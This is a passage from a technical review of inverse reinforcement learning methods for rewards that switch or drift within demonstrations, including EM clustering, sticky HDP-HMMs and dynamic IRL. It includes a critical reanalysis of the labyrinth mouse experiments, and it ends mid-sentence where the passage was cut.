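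Splitting the demonstrations can also create differences that aren't real. Suppose an animal is indifferent to water, and we have eight recordings of 25 choices each. By chance, some contain more visits to the water than others. An analyst who puts the four highest in one group and the four lowest in the other will find rewards of roughly +0.3 and −0.3, although the true reward is 0 in both. If the analyst tested the groups on new choices from the same recordings, the difference would disappear.

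More rewards also take more computation, because each EM round must solve K IRL problems. Bayesian sampling can be even slower. Mone and colleagues estimated that with a neural network for the reward and 30,000 recorded steps, one such method would need about 50 hours per round of sampling, compared with two hours in total for CoMI-IRL.

### One person who changes goal halfway

EM can separate recordings of two people with different goals, as it did above, if each recording is long enough to show which goal it reflects. But it can fail when one person changes goal during a recording. Suppose the animal's 200 choices come from four recordings of 50, and in each one it is thirsty for 25 choices and then sated for 25. Every recording then contains 25 visits to the water and 25 visits home. However EM divides the responsibilities, the weighted average is the same, so every cluster ends up with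 x = 0, even with 20 clusters instead of two.

When the timing varies, the method can fail while appearing to succeed. If thirst ends after 40 choices in two recordings and after 10 in the other two, EM finds two clearly separated clusters, with x at about +1 and −1. The animal never had either reward. The clusters reflect how long it stayed thirsty in each recording.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* notes this limitation in both Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method and Choi and Kim's, which assume that a single reward produces each trajectory. CoMI-IRL builds this assumption in more firmly, because part of its training pushes together the vectors of segments sampled from the same demonstration. If the goal changes halfway through, the network learns to reduce the difference between the vectors for the two halves.

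An observer could cut every recording into short pieces and cluster those. If the observer already knew the rewards, only about 1.4% of thirsty pieces would look more like sated ones with five choices per piece. With one choice per piece, the error would rise to 12%, even with the rewards known. Longer pieces are more likely to include a change between thirst and satiety. Cutting also discards the order of the pieces, which is useful because an animal that was thirsty a moment ago is probably still thirsty.

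## Rewards that switch within a demonstration

An animal that drinks its fill halfway through a recording needs one reward label before that point and another after it. The clustering methods attach one hidden label to each demonstration, whereas switching models attach one to each time step. Labelling each step allows any mixture of rewards within a recording, but 200 choices with two possible labels each have 2²⁰⁰ possible labellings, most of them implausible. A switching model therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about how one label follows another.

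### Subgoals without an order

How and Michini assumed nothing about this. They broke the demonstrations into single pairs of a state and an action, then sorted the pairs with the same kind of Dirichlet process that Choi and Kim applied to whole demonstrations. Each cluster has a subgoal, a single state g with a positive reward, and every other state has a reward of zero. The model generates each pair in three steps:

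1. The agent, in state s_i, joins an existing cluster or starts a new one, and larger clusters are more likely to gain members.
2. A new cluster draws its subgoal from a prior P(g).
3. The agent chooses its action a_i from the Boltzmann policy for its cluster's subgoal.

To fit the model, How and Michini use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. The sampler redraws the label of each pair by the same rule that sorted whole demonstrations, and redraws the subgoal of each cluster j using

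P(g_j | everything else) ∝ P(g_j) · Π_{i in cluster j} P(a_i | s_i, g_j)

How and Michini consider only states that the demonstrator visited as possible subgoals, so they can solve the planning problem for each candidate once, in advance. In one test this took 15 seconds, but each round afterwards took 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for three single-reward methods. Arora and Doshi caution that the likelihood still takes a lot of computation when the state space is large and the trajectories are long.

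In the most telling experiment, a simulated agent on a 20 by 20 grid visited three subgoals in turn and returned to its start. From five such loops, the sampler recovered all four subgoals, including the starting point. Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum-margin planning and Bayesian IRL never converged to a policy that matched the loops. When a single reward had produced the data, How and Michini's method matched the demonstrations as well as the others did. However, How and Michini scored every method on the choices used to fit it, which favors a model with more rewards.

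The model's main limit is that it ignores the order of the state-action pairs, so shuffling them would leave the posterior unchanged. Michini and How count this as a strength, because the result does not depend on where a demonstration begins and a path can return to its start. But in another of their tests, the sampler had found the correct subgoals after 100 rounds while the labels of some ambiguous steps were still uncertain. The steps just before and after would often resolve such cases. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) extends the model to address its limits.

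### Why a plain Dirichlet process switches too often

Under How and Michini's prior, the probability of a label depends on how common the label is, regardless of which label came before it. With two equally large clusters, neighbouring choices would have different labels half the time, so we would expect about 100 switches in 200 choices.

Suppose we apply this to the recording in which the imaginary animal's thirst ends halfway. Call the reward x = +2 the water intention and x = −2 the home intention. Considered alone, each visit to the water comes from the water intention with probability 0.88, and each visit home with probability 0.12. The most probable labels therefore match the choices, and every slip looks like a brief change of goal. The labels switch about 42 times, although the animal's thirst changed once.

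The model could not learn the two rewards from this recording either. An equal mix of x = +2 and x = −2 predicts water half the time, but so does an equal mix of +5 and −5, or a single reward of 0. Rewards are easier to learn in a gridworld because one subgoal predicts different actions in different cells. The pairs in a cluster therefore narrow down the subgoal together, even without their order.

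### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model makes each label depend on the one before it. A transition matrix A holds the probabilities, where A_jk is the chance that the next label is k if the present label is j. If the animal has a 5% chance of switching at each choice, the matrix is

| From | To water intention | To home intention |
|---|---|---|
| Water intention | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Home intention | 0.05 | 0.95 |

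The likelihood of one demonstration is now a sum over every possible sequence of labels:

P(D) = Σ_{ℓ_1, …, ℓ_T} ρ_{ℓ_1} π_{ℓ_1}(a_1 | s_1) Π_{t=2…T} A_{ℓ_{t−1} ℓ_t} π_{ℓ_t}(a_t | s_t)

where ℓ_t is the label at step t, ρ_k is the probability of starting with intention k, and π_k is the Boltzmann policy for its reward. Nobody has to add up the 2²⁰⁰ terms one by one. Forward filtering gets the same total in a single pass, by keeping only the probability f_t(k) that intention k is active at step t, given the choices up to and including that step. Each step has a prediction and a correction:

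p_t(k) = Σ_j f_{t−1}(j) A_jk

f_t(k) = p_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_l p_t(l) π_l(a_t | s_t)

The denominators, multiplied together, give P(D).

An observer with the whole recording can also use what happened later. Smoothing makes a second pass, backwards from b_T(k) = 1:

b_t(j) = Σ_k A_jk π_k(a_{t+1} | s_{t+1}) b_{t+1}(k)

The smoothed probability q_t(k) is proportional to f_t(k) · b_t(k).

Suppose the animal chooses water, home, home, home, and the observer starts with equal probabilities for the two intentions. The first choice raises the probability of the water intention from 0.5 to 0.88. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12, or about 0.84, before the second choice. The visit home then brings it down to (0.84 × 0.12) / (0.84 × 0.12 + 0.16 × 0.88), or about 0.42. The full calculation gives these probabilities of the water intention:

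| Choice | Predicted, before the choice | Filtered, after the choice | Smoothed, after all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Home | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Home | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Home | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the fifth choice, this observer predicts water with a probability of about 0.17. The pooled estimate of x = 0 from the balanced data predicts water with a probability of 0.5 at every step.

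Smoothing reinterprets the first choice in light of the later ones. The visit to the water looked like thirst at first, but after three visits home it looks more like a slip by a sated animal, because a slip has a probability of 0.12 and a switch only 0.05. The Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of labels, assigns the home intention to all four choices, a sequence with a probability of 0.68.

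The chance of a switch also keeps the filtered probability of the water intention at or below 0.992, however many visits to the water the observer sees in a row. A visit home then lowers it to 0.69, and a second to 0.22. By contrast, the Bayesian observer who allowed no change needed 100 sated choices to undo the effect of 100 thirsty ones.

If the rewards and the switching rate are unknown, EM can estimate them in much the same way as it did for clusters. The E step runs the two passes and computes q_t(k). The M step refits each reward to every choice, weighted by these probabilities, by choosing the θ_k that maximises

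Σ_i Σ_t q_t⁽ⁱ⁾(k) log π_k(a_t⁽ⁱ⁾ | s_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

where i runs over the demonstrations. It also sets each A_jk to the expected number of moves from j to k, divided by the expected number of moves out of j, counting a step with no change as a move from j to itself. In the four-choice example, the water intention gets a weight of 0.32 for visits to the water and 0.09 for visits home, so its updated reward is ln(0.32 / 0.09), or about +1.24. The home intention's reward becomes about −1.45. Four choices are far too few to estimate anything, of course, but with a long recording the same update uses all 200 choices.

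Letting the reward switch within a recording solves the problem that clustering could not. In the four recordings with 25 thirsty choices followed by 25 sated ones, every cluster had x = 0, for a total log-likelihood of −138.6. The hidden Markov model with rewards of +2 and −2 reaches at least −98, even after allowing for uncertainty about when the animal switched.

### Labels that stick

The observer still has to choose the number of intentions. A Dirichlet process can leave that number open here too, but using one in a hidden Markov model does not by itself make labels persist. The usual construction, the hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP), gives each label its own row of the transition matrix and draws all the rows around a shared list of popularities β. On average, the next label is k with probability β_k, even when k is the current label, so with two equally popular labels the average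 chance of staying is one half.

Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, ran into this problem when trying to identify who spoke when in recorded meetings, without knowing the number of speakers. The plain HDP-HMM created redundant speakers and switched rapidly between them. It can explain varied data by giving each kind of observation its own label and alternating between the labels. Once the sampler starts alternating, the prior reinforces the pattern by making transitions that have already occurred more probable. The usual Bayesian preference for simpler models was too weak to prevent this.

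Their remedy adds a stickiness parameter κ. The average probability of moving from label j to label k becomes

E[A_jk] = (αβ_k + κ · 1[j = k]) / (α + κ)

where α controls how closely the rows follow β, and 1[j = k] is 1 when the label stays the same and 0 otherwise. With two equally popular labels, α = 1 and κ = 9 give an average chance of staying of (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 0.95, which is the value in the animal example. Setting κ to 0 restores the plain version. The data can inform κ, because Fox and colleagues treat it as another unknown with its own prior.

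Stickiness makes it harder for a sampler that changes one label at a time to merge duplicate labels. Such a sampler can give the animal's morning thirst and evening thirst different labels, and every intermediate step toward merging them breaks up a long run. Fox and colleagues avoid this by redrawing the whole sequence of labels at once, using a version of the forward and backward passes.

Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, brought the sticky prior into IRL. Their model treats complex behaviour as a sequence of simpler behaviours, each represented by an ordinary MDP, with the sticky HDP governing the switches between them. Like PolicyWalk, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to learn the posterior from recorded behaviour. They tested it on learning, prediction and classification in a simulated surveillance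 scenario, using agents they had programmed themselves.

The sticky prior also makes the strong assumption that an intention's chance of ending doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. With a 5% chance of switching at each choice, an intention lasts 20 choices on average, but one that has already lasted 100 is no more likely to end at the next choice than one that has just begun. This was a reasonable approximation for speakers in meetings, since Fox and colleagues found that speaking turns had roughly the distribution of lengths it implies. It is less suitable for an animal that drinks until it is full. In the original version, all labels also have the same expected persistence. *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* (2024) describes a refinement from 2021 that gives each label its own probability of persisting, so that thirst could typically last longer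 than satiety.

### Switches that depend on the state

People often change their minds for a reason that an observer can see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) gives the example of a driver taking the highway to lunch who changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. The paper's model lets the transition matrix between intentions vary with the state, so at each step the present state and the previous intention determine the probabilities of the next intention. The agent then follows the Boltzmann policy for that intention's reward.

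If the circumstances that influence switching are recorded as a vector ψ(s), the probability of moving from intention j to intention k is

A_jk(s) = exp(ω_jk · ψ(s)) / (1 + Σ_{l≠1} exp(ω_jl · ψ(s))) for k ≠ 1

and intention 1 gets the remaining probability. The weights ω are unknown. Without such a vector, the model needs separate switching probabilities for every visited state.

Nguyen and colleagues fit all the model's parameters with EM and use the Viterbi algorithm to cut each trajectory into segments. They start EM from 20 random points to reduce the risk of a poor local optimum. If the probability of switching is fixed at zero, the method becomes Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' clustering, so comparing the two isolates the effect of switching.

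One test used a 5 by 5 grid on which an agent heading for a destination sometimes met a barrier. At a barrier it turned back towards its starting point with probability 0.269, and elsewhere it almost never did. The researchers fitted the model without the trajectories that passed through one particular barrier cell. The model still closely predicted the switching probabilities at that cell, because it had learned the effect of barriers in general.

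They also analysed GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis that shared an origin and a destination, on a network of 193 road segments. In the model, the taxi's speed could trigger a switch between rewards. With two rewards, the model found one intention to drive straight to the destination and another to detour along either of two particular roads. With three, two of the rewards were similar. Drivers with the direct intention very rarely changed it at any speed, while those with the detour intention tended to keep it at low speed and drop it at high speed. In one trace, the Viterbi segments show the driver leaving an expressway slowly on an uphill slip road with the detour intention, then switching to the direct one after turning onto flatter ground. Clustering missed the detours and gave two rewards that both meant driving directly.

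On the taxi data, the switching model also had a higher log-likelihood than clustering. The score covers all 59 traces, including those used for fitting, so some of the gain may come from the extra parameters. No one can check the inferred intentions against what the drivers were thinking. The traffic explanation is plausible, but speed also depends on the road, so a driver's position alone might account for some of the apparent effect of speed.

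Ziebart and colleagues used state augmentation to let the time of day change how much a driver disliked a motorway. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the speed on a road instead changes the chance that one whole set of preferences replaces another. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their model does not reduce to an ordinary single-reward problem, because the driver observes the speed on a road only after reaching it and so cannot plan around future switches. They therefore work out a policy for each intention in advance, as though that intention would last forever, which keeps the planning assumption of the original single-reward formula. The observer must fix the number of rewards beforehand.

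### Motorway drivers, Twitter accounts and a dam

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for practical methods that work from recordings, without a simulator, and avoid solving any planning problem. If a policy with parameters θ is optimal for reward weights w, no small change in θ can increase its return w · μ(θ), so the derivative of the return must be zero. They fit a policy to the recorded choices, estimate how each feature expectation in μ(θ) would respond to small changes in θ, and find the non-negative weights, summing to 1, that bring the weighted sum of these responses closest to zero. The method for choosing the weights allows for noise in the estimated responses.

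Two of their case studies have several experts, each of whom keeps the same reward throughout. In the first, ten people drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, for 50 recordings of 40 seconds each. Three features penalised leaving the right lane free, changing lanes and staying close behind another car. EM with four clusters gave these groups:

| Drivers | What the inferred weights and behaviour suggest |
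|---|---|
| 3 | Keep right, and overtake slower cars |
| 5 | Keep up speed, and rarely use the right lane |
| 1 | Keeps right, but changes lane rarely and late |
| 1 | Moves right as soon as there is room |

Sorting the drivers by their average features instead put two of the faster drivers in the same group as the three who kept right. Likmeta and colleagues then trained a policy on each inferred reward. Drivers from other groups scored poorly on each reward, which is some evidence that the rewards describe real differences. For one group, though, the trained policy scored worse than all the drivers, apparently because training had failed.

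The second case study used 468,304 tweets and retweets from 5,759 accounts. The researchers did not know which tweets a user had seen, so they assumed a 1% chance of seeing each tweet from an account the user followed. The method found three groups: users who often retweeted popular posts, users who seldom retweeted, and accounts that retweeted everything popular. On inspection, most of the accounts in the last group were commercial, including bots and companies. The method did not use information about who owned an account, so this finding gives the grouping some independent support.

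The expert in the third case study is a single operator, who controls the release of water from Lake Como in northern Italy and whose goals may change. Farmers downstream want the lake to store melted snow for the summer, when they irrigate about 1,400 square kilometres. Storing it raises the lake and floods the city of Como, which is at the lowest point of the shore. A long record may contain several regimes, periods in which the operator's balance between such aims stays constant.

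To find changes over time, Likmeta and colleagues divide the record into T consecutive trajectories and assume that the number of regimes, k, is known. They choose the boundaries between regimes, and the weights w_j for each regime, to maximise

Σ_j log P(D_j | w_j)

where D_j contains the trajectories in regime j. The best division into k regimes consists of a last regime plus the best division of everything before it into k − 1, so a dynamic programme can find it without trying every combination. It does need a separate fit for every possible run of consecutive trajectories, which comes to about 1,800 fits for a record of 60.

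The method of Likmeta and colleagues places boundaries only between trajectories, so it would miss an animal's change of goal within one. It also never returns to an earlier reward, because they consider it unrealistic to group periods that are not adjacent. That makes sense for an operator whose priorities shift over the years. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, chose a hidden Markov model because the same speaker talks repeatedly during a meeting.

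Thirst is more like the speaker. If it comes and goes in eight blocks, a method that fits each block separately must estimate eight values of x, while a hidden Markov model that labels the blocks correctly estimates only two and has more choices from which to estimate each. But if the reward differs slightly between blocks with the same label, giving them the same value hides those differences.

### A few fixed rewards, reused

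In a hidden Markov model with two intentions, each intention's reward parameters stay fixed. Every recording uses the same pair of rewards, and the water intention means x = +2 every time it appears. Because the rewards are shared, longer stretches of thirst in other recordings help estimate the reward that applies during a short one. The models of animal behaviour in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also belong to this family.

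A model that switches between fixed rewards is less accurate when an animal becomes sated gradually. Partway through, the animal may be indifferent, with x = 0. A model with rewards of +2 and −2 can represent this only as uncertainty about which intention is active. With a probability of 0.5 for each, it predicts the next choice correctly, but it gives a 38% probability to two visits to the water in a row, compared with 25% for an indifferent animal. Adding intentions at +1, 0 and −1 would make the reward change in smaller steps, but would leave fewer choices for estimating the reward of each intention.

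## Rewards that drift smoothly: dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in mice

*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) introduces dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), which lets the reward change a little at every time step. DIRL can model an animal's shift from thirst through indifference to satiety without a separate intention for each stage. Ashwood and colleagues intended the method for neuroscientists, who had made little use of IRL, and suspected that the assumption of a fixed reward was one reason why.

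### Goal maps and their weights

A reward that could take any value in any location at any time would need one number for every pair of a location and a time step. DIRL builds the reward from a few goal maps:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_k,t · u_k(s)

Here u_k(s) is the reward that goal map k assigns to location s, and α_k,t is the weight on that map at step t. (This α is unrelated to the α in the Boltzmann policy.) The maps stay fixed while the weights change. For example, a "water" map might have a high value at the water and zero everywhere else. Its weight would then represent how much the animal wants to drink at each moment.

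With |S| locations, T steps and K maps, the model has (|S| + T) × K numbers to estimate instead of |S| × T. For a maze with 127 locations, recordings of 20 steps and two maps, that means 294 numbers instead of 2,540. This reduction matters because Ashwood and colleagues' mouse data contain only about 4,000 decisions, fewer than two for each of the 2,540 numbers. Shehab and colleagues list two kinds of prior knowledge that make a time-varying reward easier to determine: a shared basis like this one, and an assumption that the reward seldom switches.

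Each weight follows a Gaussian random walk:

α_k,t = α_k,t−1 + ε_k, with ε_k ~ N(0, σ_k²)

The weight at each step is its previous value plus a random change with mean zero and standard deviation σ_k. A small σ_k makes large changes between neighbouring steps unlikely. Ashwood and colleagues justify this smoothness by arguing that thirst, hunger and fatigue vary slowly compared with the pace of individual decisions.

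The policy is the usual Boltzmann policy with a time index:

π_t(s, a) = exp(Qᵗ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(Qᵗ(s, a′))

Qᵗ(s, a) = r_t(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) log( Σ_a′ exp(Qᵗ(s′, a′)) )

where P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. The second line is the soft Bellman equation, with the same t on both sides, so the modelled animal plans as though its present reward will last. The model has no separate parameter for how reliably the animal chooses, because the size of the weights already covers that.

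A DIRL model with only one goal map still allows the reward to change. In the water-or-home example, a single map with 1 at the water and 0 at home is enough, since α_t is then x itself and can fall from +2 to −2. With 127 locations, a single map is much more restrictive, because changing its weight can only scale every preference in the same proportion or reverse them all together. But the reward can still change, so comparing a one-map model with a two-map model doesn't test a fixed reward against a changing one.

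### Fitting the maps and the weights in turn

The maps and weights multiply each other, so DIRL estimates them alternately:

1. Start with random maps and random weights.
2. Hold the weights fixed and use gradient ascent to find the maps that maximise Σ_i Σ_t log π_t(s_t, a_t) − λ‖u‖², where i runs over the demonstrations and the penalty keeps the map values small.
3. Hold the maps fixed and find the weights that maximise Σ_i Σ_t log π_t(s_t, a_t) − ½ log |C| − ½ αᵀC⁻¹α.
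4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

The matrix C is the covariance that the random walk implies. Once σ is chosen, log |C| is constant. The last term is the sum of all squared changes in the weights, divided by 2σ², with the first weight counted as a change from zero. Abrupt changes therefore add a large penalty, and the fit will spread them out over time unless the data strongly support an abrupt change.

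How far it spreads them depends on the number of demonstrations. Suppose the imaginary animal's x drops from +2 to −2 between one choice and the next, and σ = 0.1. Leaving aside the penalty on the starting value, a single jump of 4 has a penalty of 4² / (2 × 0.1²) = 800 units of log-likelihood, while a straight ramp over n choices has a penalty of 800/n. But the ramp fits the choices less well, by about 0.1n units for each recording. With one recording, the best ramp takes about 90 choices, so a sudden change would look like a slow one. With 160 recordings that all switch at the same choice, the best ramp takes about 7 choices.

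Ashwood and colleagues similarly warn that the method needs over a hundred trajectories, because a single decision may give no information about which goal map is active. They choose the number of maps, the discount factor γ, λ and σ by trying a range of values and keeping those that best predict held-out trajectories. Fitting about 4,000 decisions took 20 minutes on a laptop.

The rewards r_t(s) are better determined than the maps that compose them. As in other IRL models, adding a constant to the reward of every location at a given step doesn't change the predicted behavior, and neither does doubling a map and halving its weights. When all the weights share the same σ, as they do in this paper, the maps can also be replaced by certain combinations of them. The table describes an animal whose interest moves from water to home in two ways. In the first pair of columns, one map has a reward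 of 1 at the water and the other has 1 at home. In the second pair, the "either" map has 0.71 at both places, and the "water rather than home" map has 0.71 at the water and −0.71 at home.

| | Weight on "water" | Weight on "home" | Weight on "either" | Weight on "water rather than home" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| End | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 |

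Both descriptions give the same reward to each place at each step, and both penalties are the same too. The objective therefore has the same value for either description, and the one the fit returns depends on where it starts. This makes the combined reward a more reliable guide than the names of the maps to what an animal valued at a given moment.

### Recovering a drift that the researchers put in

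The first test used a simulated agent on a 5 by 5 grid. One goal map rewarded only a home cell in a corner, and the other rewarded only a water cell at the bottom. The researchers drew the maps' weights from the model's own random walk, which made water the most rewarding cell for about the first 25 of 50 steps and home the most rewarding after that. They generated 200 trajectories and fitted the model to 80% of them.

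The held-out trajectories were equally probable with two maps and with three. Ashwood and colleagues chose two and accurately recovered the maps, the weights and the reward of each cell, after matching the scale, sign and order of the recovered maps to the true ones. They obtained similar results in a simulated copy of the 127-node maze.

This shows that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold, but none of them is guaranteed to hold for real mice. The simulated agent used the same Boltzmann policy and planning rule as the model, the fit received the true γ and σ, and all 200 trajectories followed exactly the same weights.

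### Seven hours in a labyrinth

The mouse data came from an earlier experiment. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a cage to a maze of tunnels and let one mouse at a time come and go for seven hours in the dark, while an infrared camera filmed from below. The maze forks six times from its single entrance, which gives 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes.

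Ten of the twenty mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only from a port at one of the maze's dead ends. When a mouse poked the port with its nose, it got one small drop, and the port then gave nothing for 90 seconds. The other ten mice had food and water in the cage and received no water in the maze. One of these barely entered the maze, and Rosenberg and colleagues excluded that mouse from their own analysis.

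All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they could walk there efficiently from the entrance, a route that requires six correct three-way choices, and late in the night about three quarters of these walks contained no wrong turn. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a mouse as exploring whenever it was in the maze but not on a direct path to the water or the exit. By that definition, the thirsty mice still explored for 84% of their time in the maze, and the others for 95%. The researchers suspected that patrolling the maze was rewarding in itself. A hand-written reward for water alone would therefore have missed most of what the mice were doing.

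### Water, then home

Ashwood and colleagues treated each trip out of the cage and back as one trajectory, with a step every second. They analysed 200 trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others, fitting to 80% and holding out the rest.

For the thirsty mice, the held-out fit levelled off at two reward maps. One had a large reward at the water port and small rewards elsewhere, and the other had a large reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, while the weight on the home map rose, so that home became more rewarding than water after about 6 seconds. A third map repeated the water map.

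The mice with free access to water also had a home map whose weight rose during each trip. Their other map, whose weight was positive at the start of a trip, gave positive rewards to many locations throughout the maze, with a particularly large one near the entrance and a very low one at home. Ashwood and colleagues call this the "explore" map and regard it as one of their most exciting findings, because they inferred it from behaviour alone in animals with no obvious goal. The water port never gave these mice any water, so it is a useful check that its inferred reward was almost identical to the average of the other locations.

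The low value at home makes the explore map hard to separate from the home map, because adding some of "home is bad" to one map and some of "home is good" to the other can leave the combined reward unchanged. The finding that the mice first valued places in the maze and later valued home does not depend on separating the maps, but the finding that exploration has its own map, with a particular shape, depends on it more.

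Ashwood and colleagues interpret the decline of the water reward as satiation and fatigue, which is hard to believe over 6 seconds. The perfect route to the port takes six steps, so the home reward overtakes the water reward at about the time the mouse arrives. The port then gives no more water for 90 seconds. The thirsty mice's trajectories lasted about 20 seconds on average (4,000 decisions divided by 200), so a trajectory of that length could include at most one drop. Even a mouse that was as thirsty as before would have good reason to leave.

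An observer could describe this with a fixed reward by adding the state of the port to the location, so that "at the port, port ready" has a high reward and "at the port, port empty" has none. In DIRL the state is only the location, so the weights have to change to account for everything else that changes during a trip.

The sizes of the inferred rewards are also hard to compare between the two groups. The best-fitting discount factor was 0.7 for the thirsty mice and 0.99 for the others. At 0.7, a reward six steps away counts for about 12% of its value, and at 0.99 for 94%. The model therefore has to infer a much larger reward at the port for the thirsty mice to explain the same determined walk towards it.

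### What the fixed-reward models got wrong

Ashwood and colleagues compared DIRL with two static models, Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method and its neural-network version. They trained each model on the same cohorts and scored it by the log-likelihood of held-out trajectories, in bits per decision. DIRL did far better than either static model on both cohorts.

They also simulated behaviour from each fitted model. In 199 of the 200 real trajectories, the thirsty mouse reached the water within eight steps. In simulations of the same length, the mouse reached it in 191 of 200 runs under DIRL and in none under either static model.

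The return journey can explain the total failure. A mouse that walks to the water and then home passes the same junctions twice, turning towards the port the first time and away from it the second. A static model with location as its only state has one set of probabilities for each junction, so at best it can split them between the two directions. If it made the right choice half the time at each of six junctions, it would walk straight to the port about once in 64 attempts, or three times in 200. More flexible rewards don't help with this, which is presumably why the neural network did no better than the weighted sum.

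The comparison therefore gives strong evidence that location alone, with a fixed reward and policy, cannot explain these trips. It gives weaker evidence that the reward is what changed, because DIRL differs from the static models in more than one way. Unlike them, it receives the time since the mouse left home. Any model given that time, or a record of whether the mouse had just been to the port, could also distinguish the outward journey from the return. Even DIRL's one-map version uses the elapsed time. A closer control would keep DIRL's code, maps and discounting but hold the weights constant over time.

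Recent history helps to predict these mice's turns. Rosenberg and colleagues fitted models without rewards to the periods of exploration, predicting each turn from the mouse's present location and about three before it. These models reduced the uncertainty at a T-junction from 1.59 bits, the value for a random choice among three directions, to about 1.24 bits. The mice strongly tended to alternate left and right turns and to go forward rather than back, which accounted for much of the pattern. The 1.24-bit figure isn't comparable with DIRL's scores, which cover different stretches of behaviour and different sets of actions.

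A smaller concern is that the held-out trajectories used for the comparison were also used to choose settings, and DIRL had more settings to choose from. This could inflate DIRL's score slightly, but hardly enough to explain 191 arrivals against none.

### One time course for every mouse

DIRL's weights vary by time step but not by mouse or trajectory, so all 200 trajectories of the thirsty cohort must follow the same rise and fall. If one mouse lost interest in water after 5 seconds and another after 15, the model would have to fit a compromise between the two.

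Ashwood and colleagues dealt with this by selecting similar trajectories. They wrote each trajectory as a string of visited nodes and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. They then clustered the strings by this measure and analysed the largest cluster in each cohort. The selection also removed roughly the first 25 trajectories of each animal, which suited the researchers because they did not want to study learning.

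The analysis uses 200 selected trajectories, though the thirsty mice made over a thousand trips during the night, more than a hundred each. The selection is also atypical, because almost all the trajectories in DIRL's main result go directly to the port, and the inferred reward shifts to home soon afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the thirsty mice's trips began with a visit to the port, and that after a drink the mice went on exploring about 90% of the time. "Water, then home" describes the selected trips well, but a model of the whole night would need a different description. Held-out trajectories from the same cluster have the same shape, so testing on them cannot reveal this.

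Some of the rise in the home reward follows from how Ashwood and colleagues prepared the recordings. A trip ends, by definition, when the mouse gets home. To make all trajectories the same length, they shortened the longest ones and padded the shorter ones with extra steps at home. They report that they added little padding, and staying at home was a reasonable guess because the mice spent more than half of the seven hours in the cage. But every padded step still counts in the fit as evidence that home is rewarding late in the trajectory.

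The shared clock also restarts with each trip. A trip in the first hour and a trip in the sixth have the same weights at the same number of seconds into the trip, so the model averages away any slow decline in thirst over the night. The random walk was meant to represent this kind of slow process, but in these data it describes changes within about 20 seconds.

Averaging can make abrupt changes look like smooth drift. Suppose that in each of 160 recordings the imaginary animal's x jumps from +2 to −2, but at a different step each time. When a quarter of the recordings have jumped, the pooled choices fit x = +0.8. When half have, they fit x = 0, and when three quarters have, x = −0.8. The estimated weight falls gradually, and a reader might conclude that each animal gradually loses interest in water. Selecting similar trajectories reduces this problem because their jumps come at similar times,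 but we still can't tell from smooth weights fitted to pooled data whether any individual changed smoothly.

### One mouse at a time

The same research group came to think that the changes were more like jumps. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the rewards DIRL inferred had shown discrete switches even though the model treated them as continuous. They add that DIRL has to pool trajectories from several animals and cannot explicitly represent distinct states. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* also proposes a model of discrete switches in response to DIRL.

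The 2024 model keeps the reward maps but uses only one at a time, and a hidden Markov model determines which. It doesn't need a common time course, so the researchers could fit each of the ten thirsty mice separately, using one long recording per animal. Dropping the first 20 minutes, when the mice were still learning the maze, left between 6,600 and 19,000 steps per mouse. Two priors stabilise the fit. One favours staying in the same state, and the other favours similar rewards in neighbouring locations.

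For most mice, predictions of held-out behaviour stopped improving beyond three maps. Every mouse had a water-seeking map, which was active 30 to 40% of the time. Five mice used all three maps about equally and had two distinct patterns of exploration, while the other five explored mainly with one map and used the third only occasionally. In one example mouse, each state had a 93 to 95% chance of lasting another second, which corresponds to an average duration of 14 to 20 seconds.

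DIRL's pooled weights could not show differences of this kind between individuals. In Rosenberg and colleagues' direct measurement, thirsty mice spent only 16% of their maze time at the water port or on direct paths to the water or the exit. Jha and colleagues' water-seeking state takes up roughly twice that share. The figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies cover different parts of the night and a mouse can want water without taking the shortest route. But they do show how much an estimate of the time a mouse spends seeking water depends on whether the observer counts routes or infers rewards.

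### Behaviour as a blend of motifs

A continuous mixture can represent something that a switching model cannot, an animal that pursues two things at once. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, keep the mixture but build it from different parts. Their motifs are features φ(s, a) of states and actions, which they learn from how actions lead from one state to the next, before they consider what the animal wants. They look for a factorisation

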